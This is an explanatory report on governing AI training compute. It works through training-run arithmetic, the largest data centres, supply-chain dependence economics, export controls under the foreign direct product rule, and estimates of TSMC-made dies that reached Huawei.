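# Supply-chain dependence and the monitoring of AI training compute

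## What AI training compute is and what it takes to build it

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). People who work on AI policy also use "compute" to mean the chips themselves, and governments have mostly been interested in compute in that looser sense. The United States restricts which chips companies may sell to China, and both the United States and the European Union subsidise domestic chip factories.

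### Training a model and running it

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds in text as tokens (each roughly a short word), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP.

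Running the finished model, called inference, uses its parameters without changing them. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular service produces billions of answers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an early and full statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) estimated that inference already used most AI compute. Training and inference both happen in large data centres full of specialised chips, so any such data centre could be used for either.

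### From chip to data centre

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing enormous numbers of these operations at the same time. Analysts usually measure AI chips against Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" so that they can add them up. Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. TSMC in Taiwan is the foundry for nearly all leading AI chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the processor in stacks and supplies it with data fast enough to keep it busy. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, is the source of most public numbers on the subject.

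Chips go into servers, commonly eight H100s to a server. A fast network joins the servers into a cluster so thousands of chips can work on one model at the same time. A data centre supplies the building, electricity and cooling. In its database, Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. A "site" in the statistics may therefore contain more than one cluster.

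Whether a chip needs a US export licence depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. FLOP/s alone would not give a single figure for a chip's speed, because halving the length of the numbers it works on makes them less precise but roughly doubles the speed. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the figure on which Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents, and half as many on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is about 15,800 at either length.

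Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to an unauthorised place or user. Remote access is the use of chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them. Renting is a normal business practice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers mainly rent from cloud companies. Declared compute means chips and data centres that their owners have reported to whoever is checking, and undeclared compute is everything else. Undeclared compute can be legal, depending on whether anyone had a duty to report it.

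### A run of 10^26 FLOP

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required US companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people still use the figure as a marker for a very large training run, which makes it a convenient example.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits. In practice a large cluster gets perhaps 40% of that, because processors stand idle while data arrive from memory or from other chips. The sum is then:

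- 10^26 FLOP ÷ (10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

That is some 3,600 servers. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the chips alone cost nearly $1 billion.

An AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI, so the run's computing hardware needs 29 MW. To account for cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies the hardware's power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. The run therefore needs 35 to 41 MW, or roughly 40 MW, which is about a twentieth of San Diego's average electricity use.

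Because only the number of operations is fixed, a developer willing to wait 200 days needs half the chips and half the power, about 14,500 H100s on 20 MW. Training on 8-bit numbers, where that precision is sufficient for the model, could cut the requirement by up to another half. A developer who wanted to keep a run inconspicuous would have good reason to train slowly, and any rule based only on cluster size has to account for that.

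### The largest runs and the largest sites

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the arithmetic above, that would take 145,000 H100s running for 100 days and drawing roughly 200 MW. A separate Epoch AI study of power demand gives a figure of the same order of magnitude, more than 100 MW for the largest runs, with demand growing 2.2-fold a year.

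Developers often keep the training compute of their best models secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out, so outsiders estimate it from prices, hints and comparisons. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which it labels speculative, and it thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. On that evidence, nobody outside the company can say whether training the model took more or less than 10^26 FLOP.

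The estimates also normally cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 when experiments are included. The published record is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has since used much more training compute than Grok 4 took. The long-run trend of about fivefold growth a year since 2020 suggests that someone has.

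Buildings are harder to keep secret. As of November 2026, Epoch AI ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first among operating data centres, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware, or about 36 times the 29 MW in the worked example. Musk's SpaceXAI has the second-largest, Colossus 2, with 946 MW, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824 MW. These figures are also estimates. About 80% of the time they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

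A site with more power does not always have more compute. Colossus 2 has less power than New Carlisle, but in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July, against 820,000 at New Carlisle. Running a single job at 40% utilization, the whole of Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days and repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two weeks, though many operators split their sites among customers and tasks. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI has extrapolated to around 30 such models by the start of 2027, so a threshold at that level will soon cover ordinary product launches.

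### Why govern compute and not something else

A government that wants to influence AI could in principle target the training data, the algorithms or the finished model, but anyone who has a copy of these can easily make another. Finished models are also hard to inspect. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, judges the techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate to verify those workings reliably to another party. Compute is a necessary input that can't be copied. According to Sastry and colleagues, the amount of compute is also, other things equal, among the best available indicators of how capable a system will be. The case for governing compute rests on four properties, each of which has a weakness.

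AI chips are physical objects, so customs officers can stop them at a border, unlike an algorithm that a researcher has already read. But a developer can use a chip without possessing it, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board identifies renting capacity in another jurisdiction as a way around checks that depend on the hardware's location.

AI compute can also be counted. The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, and each chip's speed and memory are known. But chips are much easier to count as they leave the factory than where they end up. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database hold only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

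An electrical load of 40 MW, let alone 1,000 MW, needs grid connections and cooling equipment that are hard to hide from satellites. However, Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, expect power shortages to push companies towards spreading single training runs over several locations, which would also make the load less conspicuous by dividing it between sites.

Finally, very few firms make the hardware. *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's survey of the supply chain (Akimitsu 2026), finds that one company does close to 90% of the advanced packaging for AI chips and three make essentially all the HBM. This concentration could weaken, because buyers those firms are not allowed to serve have a strong reason to build their own supply chains. Huawei is now doing so in China, and it already accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

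Another objection is that training compute, measured in FLOP, is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues concede this, and add that better algorithms will keep forcing regulators to move any threshold. Measures of hardware capacity have the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who counted only operations per second would have missed a good part of that increase. This weakens the case for fixed numerical thresholds more than the case for tracking chips, since better software still has to run on them.

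### Locating, restricting and monitoring

"Governing compute" covers three tasks: locating chips, restricting who may buy or use them, and monitoring what they are used for. Export controls are mainly an attempt to restrict access, while proposed treaties between states rely on locating and monitoring chips.

The tasks support one another, though each needs its own tools. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how two rival governments could check that neither is conducting a forbidden training run. Their procedure is to locate the chips, rule out the facilities that could not support such a run, and then check what the remaining ones compute. Restricting access to chips through export controls also helps, in their view, because fewer countries then have large stocks and fewer governments need to consent to the scheme.

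Outsiders have been able to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, but not to prevent it from opening or to tell what it is used for. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, based on satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the site's cooling equipment. The site opened despite American restrictions on selling Nvidia's best chips to China because it runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. It could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days if its chips reached the 40% use assumed in the worked example, but an estimate of capacity cannot show whether Huawei has done such a run or has used the chips to serve customers instead. Even a continuous record of the site's power consumption might not show this, since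 Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from such outside measurements when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it.

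## How dependence on foreign inputs is measured and when it gives power

An export control can stop a buyer, slow it down or, as at Horinger, send it to another supplier. The outcome depends on how badly the buyer needs the input and how quickly it can find a replacement. Trade statistics are the usual starting point for measuring this dependence, but they are a poor guide for AI chips.

### Face-value and look-through exposure

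An intermediate good is a part, material, tool or service that a producer uses up in making something else, such as a memory stack in an AI chip. The simplest measure of a manufacturer's dependence on a country is the share of its intermediate goods that it buys directly from there. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, call this face-value exposure. This measure misses what the manufacturer's suppliers bought abroad. Look-through exposure also counts those purchases, at every tier of suppliers.

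Suppose an American manufacturer buys 10% of its inputs from country C and 30% from country T, and inputs from C make up 20% of the value of T's goods. The manufacturer's face-value exposure to C is 10%. The goods from T contain another 30% × 20% = 6%, so the manufacturer's look-through exposure is 16%. This figure covers only two tiers of suppliers, and it would be higher if T also bought from a country that buys from C.

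Nobody can follow every chain by hand. General Motors had 856 direct suppliers, according to a study that Baldwin and colleagues cite, and an estimated 18,000 further up the chain. The economist Wassily Leontief found a way round this by working with whole sectors instead of firms. Let A be a table in which each entry gives the dollars of input that the column's sector needs from the row's sector to produce one dollar of output. To deliver a set of final goods, an economy has to produce the goods themselves, the inputs to them (A), the inputs to those inputs (A²), and so on without end. The sum has a simple closed form:

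total requirements = I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series converges because each sector spends less than a dollar on inputs for every dollar of output. In the example above, the 10% comes from A and the 6% from A².

An international input-output table has a row and a column for every sector in every country, so analysts can trace Chinese steel through a Canadian axle into an American car. But the table averages everything within a sector, which can include both memory stacks for AI chips and cheap keyboards.

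### How exposed American industry is

Baldwin and colleagues applied this method to OECD tables covering 65 economies from 1995 to 2018. For each of 17 American manufacturing sectors, they computed the share of manufactured inputs that came from each country on a look-through basis. China was by far the largest foreign source in 2018, with an average share of 3.5%, close to three times Canada's. In the vehicle sector, China's share was 5.1%, about four times the face-value figure. China was the top foreign supplier to about 5% of the sectors in 1995 and to all of them except pharmaceuticals in 2018. Chinese manufacturers depended much less on the United States, which supplied an average of 0.6% of their manufactured inputs.

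Still, 3.5% is small, and over 80% of American industrial inputs come from the United States. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that foreign exposure is larger than it looks but modest for the economy as a whole. They don't think this should reassure anyone about a particular good, since American car makers closed factories for lack of chips despite the high domestic share of inputs. They advise governments to look at individual products rather than manufacturing as a whole.

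Customs data give finer product detail. For about a quarter of the 18,043 products that the United States imported in 2018, one country supplied at least 80% of the import value. But customs records don't show where a product's own inputs came from or which industry bought it. Analysts can therefore trace many tiers of suppliers or see fine product detail, but they can't yet do both for the whole world.

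The averages are most misleading for chips. In her comment on the paper by Baldwin and colleagues, the economist Pinelopi Goldberg pointed out that Taiwan's look-through share was below 1% in every American manufacturing sector. Yet she also cited a 2021 industry estimate that Taiwan had about 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips.

Averaging is only part of the reason. American electronics firms make a narrow range of goods at home, so the sector appears to need few inputs, as Baldwin and colleagues warn. Also, when a cloud company imports a finished server, national accounts record it as an investment, not an intermediate good, so a data centre full of chips from Taiwan can add nothing to the measured exposure of American manufacturing. A low look-through figure is therefore close to uninformative about the hardware that trains AI models.

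### Why a small share can do large damage

Exposure shares also don't measure how easily buyers can find substitutes. American clothing makers had the highest look-through exposure to China of any sector, at 6.3%, but they can switch suppliers fairly easily because many countries export textiles. A maker of truck transmissions would have a harder time.

Under Hulten's theorem, a well-known result in economics, a small change in the productivity of one input changes total output in proportion to the share of spending on that input. Elliott and Jackson (2025) prove a long-run version in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*. If an input makes up 5% of costs and producers lose a tenth of it, output should fall by about 0.5%. But the theorem holds exactly only for very small changes. The effect of a larger change also depends on how easily producers can substitute other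 inputs, so a small share of spending doesn't guarantee that losing an input is harmless.

Economists measure how easily producers can substitute one input for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 1, they change it just enough to keep each input's share of spending constant. At σ = 0, they use the inputs in a fixed ratio regardless of price, as carmakers do when they fit one steering wheel per car.

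The correction to Hulten's theorem takes a few lines. Let a producer combine an input X with everything else, Z, according to the standard production function with constant elasticity, and choose units so that both quantities start at 1:

Y = [s·X^ρ + (1 − s)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The parameter s is the input's initial share of cost. Now hold Z at 1 and change the logarithm of X by Δ. Output becomes:

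log Y = (1/ρ)·log(s·e^(ρΔ) + 1 − s)

At Δ = 0, the first derivative of this expression is s and the second is ρ·s(1 − s). Expanding to second order gives:

change in log output ≈ s·Δ + ½·s(1 − s)(1 − 1/σ)·Δ²

The first term comes from Hulten's theorem. The second is zero when σ = 1 and negative when σ < 1, so poor substitutes make a loss worse.

If an input has a cost share of 5% and Δ = −0.3, about 26% of its supply disappears. With σ = 1, output falls by 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%. With σ = 0.1, the second term is ½ × 0.05 × 0.95 × (−9) × 0.09, or about −1.9%, and the total loss is 3.4%. This is too low because the second-order approximation is inaccurate for a cut this large, and the exact formula gives 5.7%. At σ = 0, output falls by the full 26% whatever the input's cost share, because the producer can finish only as many units as it has parts for.

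Elliott and Jackson think that the first months of a shortage closely resemble σ = 0, because contracts fix who gets what and manufacturers can't redesign their products quickly. Their example is integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion that feeds into final goods worth about $5 trillion. In the long run, a 5% loss of productivity in making circuits costs about 5% of $500 billion, or $25 billion. In the short run, a 5% shortage of circuits prevents the production of 5% of the goods that contain them, a loss of about $250 billion.

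The $250 billion is an upper bound. A factory with a second, unaffected supplier loses less, and once prices can adjust, the remaining circuits go to cars before cheap toys. But a study that Elliott and Jackson cite supports the general pattern. It estimates that Japan's 2011 earthquake reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points, including effects on customers and suppliers elsewhere, and local damage explains less than 0.1 points of that.

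A large foreign share of an input can also be less dangerous than it looks. Yann Calvó López and Benjamin Golub, in a second comment on Baldwin and colleagues, cite German gas. Russia supplied around 55% of the gas Germany used in March 2022, and some forecasters expected a total embargo to cut German GDP by 6 to 12%. Russian deliveries ended that summer, but Germany had only a very mild recession. Utilities and factories bought liquefied gas from elsewhere or switched fuels, and firms that had never relied on Russian gas took over some of the orders.

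Advanced chips are harder to replace than gas. Buyers can use Norwegian gas in place of Russian gas, but a chip designer who loses access to a foundry has to rework the design for a different manufacturing process, if another foundry can make the chip at all.

### How long a shortage lasts

The formula gives the depth of a loss but not its duration. A chokepoint is a step of production held by so few suppliers that withholding it stops the steps after it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that a chokepoint's power depends on inventories, switching costs, and the time needed to qualify a new supplier or build new capacity, as well as market share. Qualifying a supplier means testing whether its part works reliably in the buyer's product.

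A hypothetical example shows how these combine. Suppose a buyer with three months of stock loses its supplier. If another supplier has spare capacity and qualification takes nine months, production stops for six months. If nobody has spare capacity and a new plant takes three years to build before qualification can begin, production stops for 42 months. Doubling the stock to six months would halve the first gap but shorten the second by only 7%, so stockpiles are useful mainly against brief interruptions.

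A replacement with the right technical specifications may still not be usable right away. Buyers who switch processors may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers, which is one reason Nvidia's customers are slow to change suppliers.

It also matters whether the buyer uses up the input. A gas-fired power station stops when its fuel runs out, but a data centre cut off from new chips can keep running on the ones it has. Withholding finished AI chips therefore limits how fast a country's compute can grow but does little about the compute it already has. Withholding memory or manufacturing tools limits how many chips the country can make for itself.

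### From dependence to power

In 1945, the economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how trade becomes power. He studied how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Conversable Economist's *geoeconomics and rethinking the logic of trade* (2026) describes his central point as a distinction between mutual and equal benefits. Both sides gain from voluntary trade, but one may be able to do without it much more easily. In Akimitsu's summary, a large state can use this imbalance by steering trade towards smaller partners and then exploiting the dependence it has created.

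Elliott and Jackson turn this asymmetry into a number. They define country i's power over country j as the largest ratio that i can achieve, by withholding some of its trade, between the percentage of GDP that j loses and the percentage that i loses itself:

power of i over j = maximum of (% of GDP lost in j ÷ % of GDP lost in i)

In a worked example, country i has 70 units of labour and country j has 50. Country i ships 10 units of an input to j each period. If it ships 9 instead, one unit of labour becomes idle in i and five in j, because j needs the input for a long chain of further work. Country i loses 1/70 of its GDP, or 1.4%, while j loses 5/50, or 10%. The ratio of these losses, 7, is i's power over j. If i stopped shipments altogether, all of j's labour would be idle but only a seventh of i's. Since this is the only trade between the two, j's power over i is the reciprocal, 1/7.

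Real economies trade thousands of goods, so two countries can each have a lot of power over the other through different inputs. The best input for a country to withhold is one that takes few of its workers to make and supports a lot of production in the target country but little at home. Elliott and Jackson give China's rare-earth metals and magnets as an example.

Their basic calculation assumes that the target does not respond strategically. They show in an extension that a target can shift some of the damage back to the country that started the dispute by redirecting its remaining supplies. GDP is also an imperfect measure for AI. A ratio below 1 means that the country withholding the input hurts itself more than its target, which normally makes the threat hard to believe. But a government that wants to slow a rival's military use of AI might accept the larger loss. Losing chips that are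 very important for training models may also have little effect on the rival's GDP for now.

Across whole economies, a country's power in trade depends mostly on the size of its economy. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates this power with a model of the world trade network and finds that a handful of economies have far more of it than the rest, largely because the same loss of trade is a smaller fraction of a larger economy. The trade balance is a poor indicator of this power. A small economy can still control a chokepoint in one product, as Taiwan's share of advanced chip production shows.

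Controlling a chokepoint usually takes several governments. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines geoeconomics as a country's use of its economic strength to influence foreigners. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country that makes joint threats across separate economic relationships. Joint threats are stronger than separate ones. If a factory can buy a machine from either of two countries, for example, neither can do it much harm alone, because it will buy from the other. A government that can persuade both countries not to sell has real power over the factory. Similarly, Goldberg argues that the United States can keep advanced chips from China only if the other countries in the supply chain cooperate.

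Leverage also requires that the threat be conditional. If a government will lift a restriction in exchange for a concession, the target has a reason to concede. A permanent restriction can still slow a rival down, but the rival gains nothing by complying and might as well spend its money on replacing the restricted input.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a second kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many global networks run through a few hubs, and *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) summarises two ways a state with legal authority over a hub can use it. The state can deny others access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. For example, the United States has used data from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments, to trace terrorist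 financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because of European sanctions.

A foundry is a hub in the same sense. Its order book records who is buying how many chips of which design, and the government of the country where it operates can demand to see it. For monitoring AI compute, this information is at least as useful as the ability to block customers. The two uses conflict because a blocked customer stops appearing in the order book, so a government that blocks everyone it is worried about can monitor mainly its friends. If a blocked customer moves to a foundry in its own country, outsiders have to go back to estimating from a distance, as with Horinger.

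### What decoupling would cost

Decoupling is the deliberate reduction of trade and supply links between two economies. Góes and Bekkers (2023), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, simulated a world split into a Western and an Eastern bloc, assigning countries by how similar their foreign policies are. In one version, trade between the blocs becomes prohibitively expensive. In another, the blocs raise tariffs on each other by an average of 32 percentage points.

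Góes and Bekkers's model differs from others in that importing makes producers more productive, because firms learn from the inputs they buy. Productivity in each sector therefore depends partly on how advanced its foreign suppliers are, and cutting trade deprives a country of future ideas as well as cheap goods. In the model, a full split reduces welfare by as much as 12% in some regions. Poorer regions lose the most because they have the most to learn. The losses would be much smaller without the learning effect, so the 12% figure depends heavily on how strong that effect really is. Góes and Bekkers set its strength by matching the model to past GDP growth.

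Another version of the analysis decouples only electronic equipment, the sector where governments had already gone furthest. Welfare losses range from 0.4 to 1.9%. These are substantial for a single sector, but a government convinced that national security was at stake might well accept them.

The electronics result is a weak guide to what would happen to AI compute. The simulation has no neutral bloc, so no third country can trade with both sides or pass goods between them. It treats electronic equipment as one sector, grouping advanced AI processors with consumer gadgets. It also describes long-run outcomes, after producers have found new suppliers and prices have adjusted, so it omits the months when factories stand idle for lack of a part, which Elliott and Jackson consider the most costly. Productivity in the model grows as a by-product of trade rather than through deliberate research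 programmes, which leaves little room for a government that responds to losing access by subsidising a domestic industry.

Look-through exposure is another reason to expect decoupling to be difficult. When an American firm moves its orders from China to Vietnam, its face-value exposure to China falls, but much of the dependence remains if the Vietnamese factory uses Chinese parts. In an interview for Brookings' *Hidden exposure* (2023), a summary of his paper, Baldwin said that disengaging from China would be much harder and slower than many people think, and perhaps impossible.

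### Whether using the power destroys it

A long-standing objection to using chokepoints at all is that a government might keep its power for longer by not using it. A country that loses an input, or fears losing it, has good reason to stockpile, subsidise domestic production and train its own engineers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* predicts that controls will encourage these responses, and even the construction of parallel supply chains. In the formula above, σ rises over time, and controls make it rise faster.

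The usual reply is that replacement can take many years, and that the delay may be all the government wanted. China's history partly supports both sides. Baldwin and colleagues show that Chinese industry's reliance on imported manufactured inputs rose sharply until 2005 and then fell rapidly. By 2018 it was about half the American level. So China has replaced foreign inputs on a huge scale before, without the pressure of American chip controls. But this took well over a decade, and China had help from foreign investors and from transfers of foreign know-how. Controls on chipmaking tools and expertise cut off much of that help, so it is hard to infer from China's success with ordinary manufactured parts how long it would take to replace the most advanced chips.

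A delay matters more when the technology is advancing quickly. Two years would hardly matter in steelmaking, but if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a country held two years behind would be training its largest models with one twenty-fifth of the leader's compute.

Refraining from a cut-off might not preserve the dependence either. A target that believes a cut-off is likely has reason to start preparing, whether or not the cut-off comes. This objection is strongest when a government threatens often but withholds little, because its rival then has a reason to build a replacement and can still buy what it needs to build one.

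## Who makes the parts of an AI chip, and what that lets governments count

An AI chip passes through several companies and countries before it reaches a data centre, and at most steps a few firms do nearly all the work. These firms' records, such as a foundry's order book, could help a government estimate how many chips exist.

### From design to server

Nvidia's engineers use specialised software to design an accelerator's circuit. TSMC then prints the circuit onto silicon wafers, which are discs 300 mm across, using lithography machines that project the pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Other tools deposit, etch and inspect the circuit's many layers. Finally, the wafer is cut into dies, each carrying one copy of the circuit.

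Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately. TSMC mounts the processor and its HBM stacks on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers then put the finished chips on boards and add ordinary processors, networking and cooling.

The shares below come from Akimitsu and mostly describe the market in 2025. The replacement times are order-of-magnitude estimates and assume that a newcomer can still buy everything else it needs.

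| Step | Leading suppliers | Rough time to replace | Governments with legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, about 86% | 2–3 years for a chip, longer for its software | United States |
| Design software | Three firms, 74% | Many years | Mainly the United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | A decade or more | Netherlands, United States |
| All wafer-making tools | Five firms, 70% | Several years or more | United States, Netherlands, Japan |
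| Most advanced logic chips | Factories in Taiwan, 92% | 3–5 years or more | Taiwan, United States |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, essentially 100% | Several years | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 1–3 years | Taiwan, United States |
| Server assembly | Many firms | Months | Country of assembly, United States |

The figure for Taiwan rests partly on research from 2021, so it may not fully reflect factories that have opened elsewhere since.

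Economists summarise shares like these with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's share, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000, so a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging alone contributes 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 1.2 for packaging, 2.4 for HBM and 4.9 for design software. This is roughly the number of suppliers whose order books would be worth checking to count chips.

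The evidence on replacement times is thin. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that major design and manufacturing changes typically take two to three years from concept through validation. For lithography, the best evidence is China's experience. The Netherlands blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and seven years later Chinese companies still make their AI processors with DUV machines. China has no domestic equivalent of the better DUV machines for volume production either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. A country that has to replace several steps at once will probably need longer than the table suggests.

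China has chokepoints of its own at the bottom of the supply chain. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. Gallium makes up very little of a chip's cost, so, as Akimitsu points out, the danger is a cut-off in supply rather than a higher price. China introduced export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

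The United States appears in nearly every row of the table because of the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies US export law to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software, or in plants whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. The goods don't need to contain an American part or pass through the United States, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains.

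TSMC uses American tools to make advanced chips, so to ship a controlled AI chip from Taiwan to China it needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The chip also stays under US jurisdiction when a foreign company builds it into a server.

The rule has several versions, each with its own list of goods and restricted buyers. In December 2024, BIS added two for chipmaking tools. Both apply to a foreign tool if it contains even one American-made chip, and BIS told exporters to presume that every foreign tool does. One covers a short list of tools going anywhere in China, and the other covers almost all remaining chipmaking tools, but only when they go to designated companies. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* counts 16 of these companies at the outset.

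BIS has used the rule against companies in allied countries. In June 2026, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending phone sensors and software worth about $72 million to Huawei without a licence, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). The shipments went on for four years, and Bosch itself disclosed them to BIS. The rule let BIS punish Bosch but gave it no automatic way to detect the shipments.

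US export law also applies to American goods that a company finishes abroad. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, sent partly built machines to South Korea for assembly and testing, then on to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Applied Materials argued that the work in South Korea meant the machines were no longer American. BIS rejected this argument and imposed a penalty of about $252 million, twice the value of the shipments, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

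### Counting chips from what goes into them

A finished accelerator needs working dies, HBM and a place on a packaging line. Leaving aside stocks from earlier periods, the number that companies can make in a given period can't exceed the smallest of these three figures:

- (wafers × dies per wafer × yield) ÷ dies per accelerator
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator
- accelerators that the packaging lines can handle

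Yield is the share of dies that work. The number of dies per wafer follows from geometry. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second removes the incomplete dies around the edge.

Total wafer production gives the loosest upper limit on the number of AI chips, because the same factories make processors for phones and laptops. HBM and advanced packaging are better measures because they go largely into AI accelerators and similar high-end chips. With production records from the three HBM makers and TSMC, a government could calculate an upper limit that covers nearly all accelerators made outside China's domestic supply chain. It would have to add any older stocks of dies and memory, which can be large.

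### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei's Ascend processors are a real-world test of this kind of counting. TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, so the processors should not have contained new TSMC dies. In 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC.

The die reportedly matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

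In March 2025, CSIS reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes the passage, but its headline could be misread as a count of finished processors. The newer Ascend 910C combines two dies, so 2 million dies would make about a million 910Cs. Another estimate, in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, is close to 3 million dies.

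The size of the order allows a rough check. Crypto News Navigator, a weak secondary source, attributes to an analyst at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis the claim that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. Assume that a wafer cost $10,000 and that each die had an area of 650 mm². The formula then gives about 82 dies per wafer. For yield, Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives a usual figure of 80%. The estimate is then:

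- $500 million ÷ $10,000 = 50,000 wafers
- 82 dies × 80% ≈ 66 working dies per wafer
- 50,000 × 66 = 3.3 million dies
- 3.3 million ÷ 2 ≈ 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs

If wafers cost between $8,000 and $12,000 and the yield was between 60% and 80%, the range is about 2 to 4 million dies, or 1 to 2 million processors. Both published estimates fall within this range, but that is only limited confirmation because SemiAnalysis also appears to be the source of the higher estimate.

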